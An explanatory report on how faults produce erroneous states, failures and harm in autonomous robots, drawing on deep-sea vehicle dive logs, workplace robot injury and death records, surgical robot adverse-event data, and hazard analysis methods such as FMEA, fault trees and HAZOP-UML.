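# Erroneous states that lead autonomous robots to cause harm, and how the faults behind them are identified

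## What is an erroneous state, and when does it cause harm?

An autonomous robot selects and carries out physical actions without a person directing each one. Driverless cars, warehouse vehicles, underwater vehicles and some household and surgical robots do this to varying degrees. An erroneous state is a part of the robot's internal state that is wrong and could lead the robot to behave wrongly, such as a false position estimate or an out-of-date map. Most erroneous states hurt nobody. The terms used to describe harmful ones come largely from computing. In 1980, two professional groups concerned with fault-tolerant computers formed a joint committee on terminology, and its work led to the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004).

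A robot works in a loop. Cameras, radar and lidar (which times the return of laser pulses) measure the outside world, while other sensors measure the robot itself, including the rotation of its wheels and the angles of its joints. Software combines the readings into an estimate of where the robot is and what surrounds it. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, 2004) calls this step situation recognition. A planner then chooses actions that should reach the goal and puts them in order. Execution control breaks those actions into simpler tasks and supervises them, and the motors move the machine. The loop repeats with new readings. Each stage stores values that the next stage relies on, so a planner with no defect will still produce a bad path if it receives a false position.

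### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and colleagues define a system's service as its behaviour as perceived by its users. They define a failure as the event in which that service stops being correct. An error is a part of the system's total state that may lead to a later failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

For example, a warehouse vehicle might track its position partly by counting wheel turns. If the counter works loose (the fault), the position estimate could drift half a metre from the truth (the error), and the vehicle could leave its lane (the failure). The word "adjudged" in the definition matters because somebody has to decide how far back to trace the cause. An investigator could equally name, as the fault, the missed inspection that would have found the loose counter.

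The chain also repeats inside the machine. When the counter delivers a wrong count, that is a failure of the counter and an external fault for the software that receives the count. Two engineers can therefore use different words for the same event without disagreeing about what happened, because they draw the boundary of the system in different places.

Many errors never become failures, for two reasons given by Avižienis and colleagues. Redundancy in the system, whether deliberate or accidental, may keep the wrong value from reaching the system's output. The system may also never use the value, or may overwrite it before it causes a failure. For example, the drifting vehicle might detect a wall-mounted reflector and correct its position estimate before reaching a narrow aisle. An error is latent until some mechanism signals it, and a latent error can persist for as long as nothing depends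 on the wrong value.

Under the 2004 definitions, failure is relative to what the system is for, which the written specification may describe badly. A robot can therefore comply with every line of its specification and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. Avižienis and colleagues accept that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its effects, and may argue over whether it was one.

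Other documents use the same three words differently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) follows the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, which defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the correct one. This is close to the 2004 usage, but the software vocabulary ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 differs more. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) summarises that vocabulary as saying that an error can be a human action as well as a system state, and that a fault is the manifestation of an error in software. A programmer's slip is then an error that produces a fault, whereas in the 2004 scheme a fault produces an error.

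### From failure to hazard and harm

None of this yet involves harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) sets out how the machine safety standard ISO 12100 describes the steps that lead to it. In the standard, a hazard is anything that could hurt someone or cause damage, such as a hot surface or a suspended weight. Exposing somebody to it creates a hazardous situation, and harm is the injury or damage that may follow. From here on, this report uses "hazard" for what the standard calls a hazardous situation, meaning a condition of the robot and its surroundings together from which harm can follow.

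An error causes harm only in combination with a particular scene, and only if nothing interrupts the sequence, so the description of a harm-causing state has to include the surroundings. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's map keeps it 0.4 metres clear of a marked walkway, and no sensor covers that side of the vehicle. If its position estimate is wrong by 0.5 metres in the direction of the walkway, the vehicle will run 0.1 metres over the line. In an empty hall, this does no harm. If someone is standing at the edge of the walkway, the vehicle hits their leg. The stored values are identical in both cases, so no one could tell them apart by inspecting the vehicle's memory.

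*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) defines hazardous states using sets. *W* is the set of all possible states of the world. Each state *S* contains the robot's position and orientation, its velocity, and the relative state of the objects around it. The subset *L* contains the loss states, in which an accident has occurred. The subset *H* contains the hazardous states, which have some probability of leading to a loss. For each class of loss *i*, a function *R<sub>i</sub>*(*S*) between 0 and 1 gives the probability that a hazardous state *S* ends in that loss within a limited time. The danger can come from a malfunctioning component or simply from exposure to some condition of the world.

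To describe an erroneous state in this notation, we must also include the robot's own estimate of *S*. The error is the difference between this estimate and *S*. Whether the combination belongs to *H* depends on both the estimate and *S*.

Nobody can list *H* in full. Sotomi and colleagues treat it as partly unknown and add states to it when a loss reveals them. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) gives a newer version for cars that also adds states after which the risk of harm rises, so a near miss is enough to add one. It seems clearer to say that *H* stays the same and the known part of it grows, since a state is just as dangerous before anyone discovers it.

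Arab and colleagues define a hazardous state as one with a nonzero probability of loss, which, read literally, includes almost every state of a moving car. In practice, they set a limit *λ<sub>i</sub>* for each class of loss and call for an evasive manoeuvre when the risk *R<sub>i</sub>* exceeds it and the loss would be irreversible, as an injury usually is. They also assume that the car's perception can determine at any moment whether a hazard is present. This assumption fails when the error is in perception, because the car then computes its risk from the wrong state, and *R<sub>i</sub>* may be low when the true risk is high.

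ISO 21448, a standard for driverless cars, uses a similar idea, sorting driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. The troublesome ones are both unknown and unsafe. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a search for these in simulation, which flags any scene layout in which the navigation software violates a safety boundary during the run. Flagging a scenario makes it known, so the search reduces the number of unknown unsafe scenarios, but it doesn't show how many remain.

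### Kinds of fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by eight two-way distinctions. These would give 256 combinations, of which they judged 31 likely to occur. Three distinctions matter most for robots, and one of them comes from the functional-safety standards.

A fault is active while it is producing an error and dormant otherwise. A bug in the code for reversing down a ramp, for example, is dormant on a level floor. An input or a condition in the environment activates a dormant fault, and most internal faults alternate between dormant and active. Some have activation conditions so intricate that engineers cannot reproduce them on demand, and Avižienis and colleagues say this is true of most bugs that remain in large, complex software. A robot that behaves perfectly in the workshop after an incident may therefore still contain the fault that caused it.

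Standards for functional safety (protection against malfunctioning equipment) distinguish random faults from systematic ones. Random faults occur in hardware at unpredictable times, though engineers can estimate their rate from many units. Typical examples, both listed by Possenti and colleagues, are a lidar's laser diode losing power and pixels dying in a camera chip. A systematic fault, such as an error in a camera's image-processing code, results from a mistake in design, software, manufacture or procedure, and it produces the same result every time the same conditions recur. An identical backup therefore helps more against random faults than systematic ones, because two diodes are unlikely to burn out in the same hour for unrelated reasons, while two copies of the same program contain the same bug.

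A person can introduce a fault deliberately without intending harm. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault malicious if it is meant to cause harm, as when an intruder alters a robot's software. They divide non-malicious faults into mistakes, which the person did not intend, and bad decisions, which the person intended without realising the consequences. A technician who raises a vehicle's speed limit to meet a delivery target makes a bad decision, as does an operator who breaks a procedure to deal with an unforeseen problem. An external attack usually succeeds because of a vulnerability, an internal fault that allows the external one to do damage.

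### When every part works as built

A camera system can miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume even when its lens, chip and code are all as the designers intended, because the design was not good enough for that scene. Such a limit is called a functional insufficiency and is the subject of ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the general case, in which a perception module fails to identify objects on the road under specific conditions without any hardware failure.

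The specification itself can also be insufficient. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines the simple rule that a remotely driven car should brake when it loses its radio link to the driver. A car that follows this rule perfectly may still be hit from behind, and in the paper's simulation the probability of such a collision was too large to neglect. A fallback that cannot cope with foreseeable traffic counts as an insufficiency of specification under ISO 21448.

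A functional insufficiency could be called a fault under the 2004 definitions, since they include faults in specifications. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO 21448 separates the two because insufficiencies call for different countermeasures. Engineers can replace a burnt-out diode or correct a line of code, but no repair restores an ability that the robot never had. The same work objects that the separation forces engineers to keep two sets of analyses consistent, and that ordinary sensor noise fits badly into the framework for faults, because a noisy sensor is inaccurate without being broken. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" for both, so that fog counts as an environmental fault, but they mark which entries fall under which standard.

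The distinction between the terms matters mainly because the two can look the same from inside the robot. When the camera system misses the pedestrian, the robot's list of nearby objects is wrong. That is still an error, and it leads to failure and harm in the same way as an error from a dead sensor. Only the cause differs, but a check designed to find broken parts will miss it because no part is broken.

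### Reliability and safety

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for writers of safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity (*Not All Anquan Is the Same*, 2026). Under either definition of safety, a machine can be reliable without being safe, and vice versa.

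A death at a water-bottling plant in December 2015 illustrates what an erroneous state is and when it causes harm. The plant moved its pallets with driverless forklifts that navigated by laser. According to WA FACE's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a report from the Washington State programme that investigates deaths at work, long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks. If a strip entered the vehicle's safety detection field, the vehicle treated it as an obstacle, stopped and sounded an alarm. A 45-year-old worker went to remove a strip. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, outside the area that the sensor covered. When the strip was gone, the system reset and the forks came down, crushing him against the vehicle.

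That sequence could happen without a broken part, and the vehicle was unsafe even though it worked reliably at that moment. The sensor detected an obstacle, the vehicle waited, and it resumed once the obstacle was gone. The vehicle may not even have been in an erroneous state, because its detection field really was empty. The design had no way to detect a person under the forks and relied on a procedure instead. WA FACE notes that the manufacturer's manual required workers to start an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, and signs on the vehicle warned against standing beneath the forks.

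The stops are an example of the opposite case. Other employees told the investigators that the plastic strips frequently triggered the alarms. A vehicle that halts for a scrap of plastic is an unreliable way to move pallets, but it injures nobody while it stands still with its forks steady. (It was working correctly if judged only by its rule to stop for obstacles, so the ambiguity about specifications arises here too.) The unreliability still affected safety, because each harmless stop gave somebody a reason to approach the forks. Safety engineers disagree about how often accidents begin with broken parts, and this disagreement shapes the methods they use to look for danger at the design stage.

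### The accident of 24 May 2019

A second warehouse-style accident contains nearly every link of the chain. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, describes it in *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* (automated guided vehicle). The entry's only source is an accident record from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety.

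An employee was labeling pallets beside a Messersi automated guided vehicle (AGV). The vehicle's software had previously excluded the area, but someone had changed it so that the area was now "free". The vehicle placed a pallet of sorted tile there and pinned her between two pallets. A coworker tried to press the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The employee dislocated and fractured her hip and had to go to hospital.

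That is almost the whole of the record. The labels below are an interpretation of those few sentences, and OSHA did not assign them.

| Link | What happened | How secure the label is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Someone changed the software setting for the area from excluded to free | The change is on record; the reason for it is not |
| Error | The vehicle's working data showed a place where a person was standing as available for a pallet | Inferred from the change and from what the vehicle then did |
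| Failure | The vehicle put a pallet down there | Depends on what the site wanted the area for |
| Hazard | A loaded vehicle was moving a pallet towards a spot where the employee stood with another pallet behind her | Her exact position is inferred |
| Harm | She dislocated and fractured her hip | On record |

The fault was human-made and systematic, so the vehicle would presumably have done the same thing again given the same setting and task. Avižienis and colleagues call a wrong setting that someone introduces while changing a system already in use a reconfiguration fault. It was probably not malicious, but it is impossible to tell whether it was a mistake or a bad decision. The fault would have lain dormant from the change until the vehicle first had a pallet to put in that area. If the employee had been labelling pallets elsewhere that afternoon, the same error would have left a pallet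 in an odd place and perhaps led to a complaint.

"Failure" is the most disputable label. If vehicles were still meant to be kept out of the area, the vehicle did something it should not have done. But if the site had decided to store tile there and somebody forgot that people worked in the area, the vehicle did what was intended. The better description is then a functional insufficiency, because the vehicle could set a load down in an occupied space without any effective check for a person. The record doesn't mention sensors for detecting people, so it supports either reading.

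The emergency stop belongs to a separate chain. It was meant to interrupt the first chain between hazard and harm, or at least to limit the harm. "Failed" could mean a broken switch, a wiring fault, or a stop command that the vehicle received but did not carry out. Even a working button might not have prevented the employee's fracture, because the coworker may have reached it only after the pallet had pinned her. If the defect existed beforehand, it was dormant. A vehicle can run for months with a stop button that doesn't work and show no sign of it unless somebody tests the button.

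## Which faults do robots suffer, and which injure people?

Measuring how often robots fail requires a log of every outing, because accident records leave out those on which nothing went wrong. The operators of Sentry, an uncrewed vehicle that explores the deep sea for scientists, keep such a log. After each dive, they record its statistics and write a paragraph on what the dive was for, how the vehicle behaved and why the dive ended. Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) used these reports in *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* to work out what goes wrong and how often.

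### Faults on 445 dives

The study covers 445 dives up to 2024, totalling about 5,400 hours of operation and more than 12,000 kilometres of travel. Thierauf and Scheutz count any departure from the plan as a failure event. By that measure, 192 dives (43%) had at least one failure event. Sentry still completed its mission on 168 of them, and the other 24 ended in an abort. That is roughly one affected dive for every 28 hours of operation and one abort for every 225 hours.

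This is broader than the 2004 definition of failure. If bad weather forces the operators to change the plan, the dive has a failure event even though the vehicle worked correctly. But dive reports don't include errors that nobody noticed, so the count leaves out latent errors.

Thierauf and Scheutz gave the written paragraphs to two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model first classified the dive as a success or a failure. For a failure, it then answered a fixed set of questions about cause, timing and effect, mostly from a short list of options. The models agreed fully on 264 of 387 categorisations (68%), and the researchers settled the other 123 by hand. Whenever the models disagreed about the outcome, GPT-4o had reported a failure and Claude had classified the dive as a success despite a problem. The researchers counted those dives as having a failure event. They reviewed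 only the disagreements, so they would not have caught a mistake that both models made.

The labels classify each failure by its cause, condition and effect. The cause is hardware, software, the environment or a person. The condition links the failure to a state of the robot or its surroundings. It records whether the failure was constant or intermittent, whether it came before, during or after that state, and whether the state caused it or only accompanied it. The effect is abortive if the mission ends, deviative if the robot behaves differently from what the operators expected, and degradative if something is wearing out or running down but the robot's behaviour has not visibly changed yet.

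Dive 510 shows how the scheme works and one of its limits. The operators had attached a methane sensor to Sentry's recovery hook, and the sensor's uneven drag made it hard for the vehicle to hold its course above 0.6 metres per second. Sentry finished the survey along wandering lines, and the operators planned to keep later surveys at or below that speed. The effect was deviative and the condition was a speed above 0.6 metres per second, but the cause is harder to classify because the sensor is hardware, a person decided where to mount it, and no part had broken. A model that allows only one of four causes cannot record this kind of combination.

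When repairing a robot, it matters whether a condition caused a fault or only accompanied it. Suppose a sensor stops working midway through every dive. It may have flooded because of the depth, or somebody may have set it to switch off after a fixed time. Thierauf and Scheutz accept that written reports seldom settle such questions, which generally require access to the robot's software while it is running.

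In the study, no single cause accounted for a majority of the underwater vehicle's failures. Hardware was the most common cause, which is consistent with the mechanical stress of deep water. Software failures included duplicate processes that stopped data from critical sensors from reaching the navigation system. Human errors included plans that sent the vehicle to the wrong points. Most failures were intermittent, such as a program that crashed and restarted automatically. More than one in five were constant, such as a dead actuator or the total loss of a sensor, and these were generally the ones that ended missions.

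A monitor that checked only for broken hardware would therefore miss a substantial share of Sentry's failures. The same is probably true of other robots, but their mix of causes may differ, because Sentry is a single vehicle with an expert crew and works under great water pressure. There were also no people on the seabed whom it could have injured.

### Earlier field studies

Older studies divided failures differently. Carlson and Murphy (2005) studied ground robots, including urban search and rescue robots. According to Thierauf and Scheutz, the 2005 scheme first separates physical failures from human ones. It then sorts physical failures by subsystem, such as sensors or power, and human failures by whether they arose in design or during operation. Two further labels record whether the failure ended the deployment and whether an operator could repair the robot in the field. The repair label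 is much less useful for robots that operators can't easily reach, such as those on the seabed.

Steinbauer (2011), in *A Survey on the Nature of Faults of Autonomous Robot Systems*, surveyed teams from RoboCup, a robotics competition best known for robot football. Such a survey can cover many different robots, but it depends on what the teams noticed and remember. Garcia and colleagues (2020) examined bugs in driverless-car software. Many bugs stay dormant, so a bug count cannot be converted into failures per kilometre driven.

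These studies cannot show whether faults shifted from hardware to software as robots matured. Over time, the studies moved from operators' logs to questionnaires to code, and the robots changed too. Either change could explain an apparent trend.

### Deaths and injuries at work

None of those studies set out to count injured people. For that, researchers have mostly searched records that other people keep for other purposes.

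Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths involving robots in 26 years of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' census of fatal injuries at work. The Bureau compiles the census from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and government files. The census had no separate code for robots during those years, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", and read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases the robot made direct contact with the worker while moving under its own power.

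Deaths stayed at seven to nine in each period of about five years, even though annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017. Robots may have become safer, but worldwide installations are a poor measure of how many Americans worked near robots.

Other counts of US deaths differ. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), where Layne worked, had earlier counted 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, which is 20 more than Layne's 41 in a shorter period. Layne discarded cases in which the description mentioned a robot that played no part in the death, which might explain some of the gap. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) cites a search of OSHA incident reports that found only 37 accidents from 1984 to 2013, of which 27 were fatal.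 Layne believes that 41 is too low, because the search did not include words such as "manipulator" and some descriptions gave little detail.

Severe injuries have a separate source, the reports employers send OSHA when an injury at work leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The 23 with mobile robots caused 27, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* notes that the reports cover only 32 of 54 US states and territories, because the others run their own safety programmes.

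The largest and newest collection also has the mildest injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, searched the state insurer's records for robot-related injuries at work. Three reviewers read each of 2,399 possible cases and kept 1,076. In 85% of these, the insurer paid only for medical care, and the worker missed no more than a week of work.

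Many of the claims had little to do with how a robot behaved. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robotic equipment or loading parts, and another tenth were for falls, slips and trips. In 202 cases (19%) the robot had no power. An unpowered arm can still drop on someone, but it has no running software that could be in error. In another 352 cases, the reviewers could not tell whether the power was on. They classed only 34 claims as involving an autonomous or automatic robot, compared with 815 in which a person and a robot shared a task such as assembly or welding. Statistics on "robot injuries" therefore mostly cover factory arms, and there is much less evidence about machines that choose their own actions.

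The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, which is plausible. However, they did not have reliable employee counts for all the employers, so they could not calculate a rate, and the fall could also reflect fewer people working near robots.

### Injuries during maintenance

A large share of the people in these records were repairing, adjusting or unblocking the robot. Maintenance appears in the descriptions of 24 of the 41 deaths (59%) in Layne's study. The true share may be higher, since some descriptions are too short to tell whether maintenance was involved. Of the 17 descriptions that specify the type of maintenance, 12 involve unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Maintenance appears in 8 of 19 cases before 2005 and 16 of 22 afterwards, though Layne thinks fuller descriptions may explain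 part of the increase.

Records from South Korea show something similar. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analyses 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 in which a robot injured an operator. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% during operation. Lee and colleagues associate the accidents during operation with abnormal tasks, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly. OSHA's technical manual for its inspectors cites older studies from Sweden and Japan in which many accidents also happened outside normal operation, during programming, testing, adjustment or repair.

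In one example from the manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then signaled the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker. Dirt had presumably been blocking the beam, so the robot had been standing still because of a false reading, which the cleaning corrected. Similarly, in the forklift death in Washington State, the vehicle moved once the worker had removed the plastic that had stopped it. In both cases, an erroneous or overcautious stop kept the worker safe until the worker removed its cause.

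Two entries in the robot incident register introduced earlier involve people looking for faults. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, in March 2018 a 63-year-old employee adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the equipment. The employee watched two full cycles to confirm the repair, and both passed without incident. During the third, the employee entered one robot's area, and the arm came down and killed them. The entry mentions no malfunction.

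In the other case, from February 2019, an employee troubleshooting a laser went inside the machine and closed the interlocked door. The robotic arm then ruptured the employee's intestines (*Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*). An interlock normally prevents a machine from running while its door is open. If this one worked in the usual way, it correctly detected that the door was shut, but the design relied on the false assumption that a shut door meant an empty cell.

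None of these collections includes a figure for how often the robot was moving as programmed when it hurt someone. Layne recorded whether the robot was moving under its own power, which would be true of both a normal cycle and a runaway arm. *Identifying human-robot interaction (HRI) incident archetypes* (2025), a later analysis of 303 accident reports, places more than 60% of accidents in a group called "unexpected activation", but a start can surprise the worker and still be what the program required. The same analysis found that errors in sensors and signal communication became more frequent in the later years. Without such a figure, the evidence that programmed motion is a common danger comes from individual accounts like OSHA's and from the kinds of task people were doing.

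Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents (64%) directly to unsafe behaviour, such as entering a dangerous place. If the robot cell could restart with someone inside, an investigator could equally record the accident as a design fault. That description is more useful for preventing further accidents because it identifies something to change in the machine.

### Surgical robots

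The figures for surgical robots are better because their manufacturer reports how many operations they perform. These robots are not autonomous, since a surgeon steers the instruments from a console, but they show how a complex robot fails when a person is always within its reach.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) covers 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 in a public database run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report suspected device-related events, while doctors and patients can choose to. Manufacturers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports, which included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. From 2007 onwards, there were about 83 reported injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations.

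The database includes deaths that the robot may not have caused. Most of the death reports contained little or no information. About a third cited the inherent risks of surgery, and 7% cited operator mistakes. Injuries were more closely connected with the equipment. In the reports from before 2013 that the researchers reviewed by hand, about 62% of injuries involved a malfunction.

Alemzadeh and colleagues sorted the malfunctions into five main groups, which overlap, plus a large remainder. The table adds injuries and deaths together.

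| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries and deaths | Switched to non-robotic surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 120 | 38 |
| Burnt or damaged tip covers, electrical arcing | 1,111 | 193 | 18 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 54 | 93 |
| System errors | 536 | 24 | 330 |
| Video or imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 145 |

System errors, which the robot typically signals with a code, led to a change of technique in 62% of reports and to injury or death in fewer than 5%. Damaged tip covers and arcing led to a change of technique in under 2% of reports and to injury in 17%. A likely reason is that an error code prompts the team to stop, whereas a spark can burn tissue before anyone knows that the insulation has failed. Differences in what people report could also contribute.

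Unintended operation is the group closest to an erroneous state that causes harm. It includes instruments that moved without the surgeon's command or could not be stopped. Reporters mentioned a broken component, such as a cable, in only 400 of the 1,078 cases. The others may have involved a break that nobody identified, but could equally have come from software, a bad connection or a mistake at the console.

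Changes in reporting can also greatly distort trends in the database. The FDA received 938 of the 1,391 injury reports in 2013. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices the year before, and the FDA and the press had raised concerns about robotic surgery in early 2013. When Alemzadeh and colleagues grouped events by the date of the operation and divided by the number of operations, the rate of injuries and deaths had hardly changed since 2007.

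Even rates per operation need to be compared with care. Reported deaths were 52 per 100,000 operations in heart, chest, head and neck surgery, and 6 per 100,000 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Both groups used much the same machine, but operations in the first group were more complex and the surgeons had less practice with the robot. The researchers also had to estimate the number of operations in the first group by subtracting the other specialties from the total.

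### What the counts can and cannot support

These collections measure different things, and adding them together would give a number with no clear meaning.

| Study | What it counts | Where the reports come from | Denominator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thierauf and Scheutz | Dives that departed from the plan | Sentry's operators, after every dive | 445 dives |
| Layne | Deaths at work involving a robot | Several official and public documents | None |
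| Sanders and colleagues | Hospital admissions, amputations and eye losses | Employers | None |
| Suresh and colleagues | Compensation claims involving a robot | Ohio's state insurer | None |
| Lee and colleagues | Robot accidents that injured an operator | Korean government statistics and investigations | None |
| Alemzadeh and colleagues | Suspected device-related events | Mostly manufacturers and distributors | US operations, partly estimated |

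The US workplace collections can overlap, so one accident in Ohio could appear in two of them. Each also misses cases, for different reasons. Workers may not file a claim if they fear retaliation, and very large employers tend to insure themselves, which keeps their accidents out of the Ohio data. Layne counted six deaths in Ohio from 1992 to 2017, whereas Suresh and colleagues found one claim for death benefits from 2001 to 2020. The different years may explain part of the gap, and self-insurance some of the rest. A common classification of robot injuries would help, as CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* points out, but it would not supply hours that nobody recorded.

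The records show that many people die during maintenance, but without those missing hours, nobody can tell whether an hour of it is unusually dangerous. Suppose the 17 deaths in which Layne found no mention of maintenance all happened during other work. If maintenance made up 10% of the time people spent within a robot's reach, it was about 13 times as deadly per hour as other work. If it made up 90%, it was about a sixth as deadly. The higher share is plausible because a fenced robot has nobody near it during normal production, and the people who do go inside the fence are mostly there to fix something.

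The first of these facts is enough to decide where to look for danger. The pattern appears in US death records, Korean accident reports and the older Swedish and Japanese studies, so a quirk of one country's reporting could hardly explain it. The counts are also minimums. At least 24 people died in the United States between 1992 and 2017 in robot accidents that involved maintenance, and the search may have missed others.

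## How does hazard analysis find dangerous states at the design stage?

Engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a robot could hurt someone before it is built, when it has no accident records to study and they can still change the design cheaply. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) puts the number of techniques in industrial use at more than 100, though analysts use only a few of them regularly. Four of the best known start the analysis from different points, so applying them all to one robot is useful.

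The robot is MIRAS, a motorised walking frame for people in elderly care who have trouble with walking and orientation. It has a mobile base and a moving handlebar. It helps the patient to stand up, walk and sit down, and it monitors their heartbeat and fatigue. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, describes how his laboratory analysed MIRAS with one of the four methods. The MIRAS examples for the other three methods are illustrations based on his description of the robot.

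### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst divides the robot into components and lists each one's function and the ways it could fail, called failure modes. The analyst then traces the effects of each failure mode up to the whole robot. For example, a worn contact could make the battery gauge read too high. The power system would then report enough charge for a lift when there isn't, and the robot would start to raise a patient and stop partway.

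Many analysts also rank the entries. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, for probability and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. With invented scores, part of the table for MIRAS might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Probability | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
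| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery gauge | Reads too high | Lift stops partway and the patient falls | 5 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| Lift motor | Stops | Lift stops partway and the patient falls | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Alarm transmitter | Sends nothing after a fall | Staff arrive late | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |

The resulting priority is only a rough guide, because the scores are ranks and a 4 does not mean twice as much as a 2. For a car's collision-avoidance system, Sulaman and colleagues gave the top severity score to an attacker impersonating a sensor, but the low probability score brought the priority down to 15. They warn that such numbers can mislead.

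FMEA also considers one cause at a time, so no single row of the table contains both an ageing battery and an inaccurate gauge. An ageing battery may be tolerable if the gauge is accurate, as may an inaccurate gauge if the battery is full, but the two faults together are dangerous.

### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis handles combinations of causes by working backward from the injury. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and uses logic gates to connect it to its possible causes below. An OR gate means any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur. The analyst then breaks down each cause in the same way until the remaining events are too basic to divide further.

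For MIRAS, the top event might be that a patient falls because the robot stops partway through a lift. A small tree could use five basic events:

- *P*: the patient is already too far up to drop safely back onto the seat
- *M*: the lift motor fails
- *L*: the battery holds too little charge for the lift
- *G*: the battery gauge reads too high
- *K*: the software skips the battery check

Written as a formula, the tree is:

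fall = *P* AND (*M* OR (*L* AND (*G* OR *K*)))

A cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event makes it insufficient. This tree has three minimal cut sets: {*P*, *M*}, {*P*, *L*, *G*} and {*P*, *L*, *K*}.

*P* is not a fault, since every successful lift passes through that position. The set {*P*, *M*} therefore means that a motor failure alone can injure someone, and the designers might respond with a brake that holds the handlebar in place. They might also add a second battery gauge. Both gauges would then have to read high, which makes {*P*, *L*, *G*} less likely, but {*P*, *L*, *K*} stays as it was because software that skips the check reads neither gauge. (Engineers can also give each basic event a probability and calculate the chance of a fall.)

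The main weakness of fault tree analysis as a way of finding hazards is that analysts must already have identified a hazard to use as the tree's top event.

### HAZOP-UML

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) helps people think of events that could cause harm. Chemical engineers developed it in the 1970s. They combine a quantity, such as temperature or flow, with a guide word, such as "more" or "reverse", to suggest a deviation to discuss. For example, combining "reverse" with flow suggests a liquid flowing backwards.

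A robot that helps people stand has no obvious list of quantities to analyze, so Guiochet takes them from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing systems. Each job the robot does is a use case, with conditions that must hold before, during and after it. The standing-up operation has nine such conditions, including that the patient is sitting at the start and holds both handles throughout. Applying six guide words to each of the nine conditions gives 54 deviations to consider.

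One of the nine conditions is that the battery has enough charge to raise the patient and help them sit down again. The guide word "no" describes the case where the battery doesn't have enough charge but the robot starts the lift anyway. The robot stops partway, and the patient loses their balance or falls. The analysts listed a hardware failure, a software failure and a mistake in the specification as possible causes. They recommended that the designers calculate the worst-case power consumption in advance and rely on the lower end of the battery estimate. They noted that the patient would most likely fall back onto the seat.

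The guide word "other than" gives the opposite error, in which the robot has enough charge but underestimates it. It refuses to start, which confuses the patient. The analysts rated the severity as "none" and recommended nothing.

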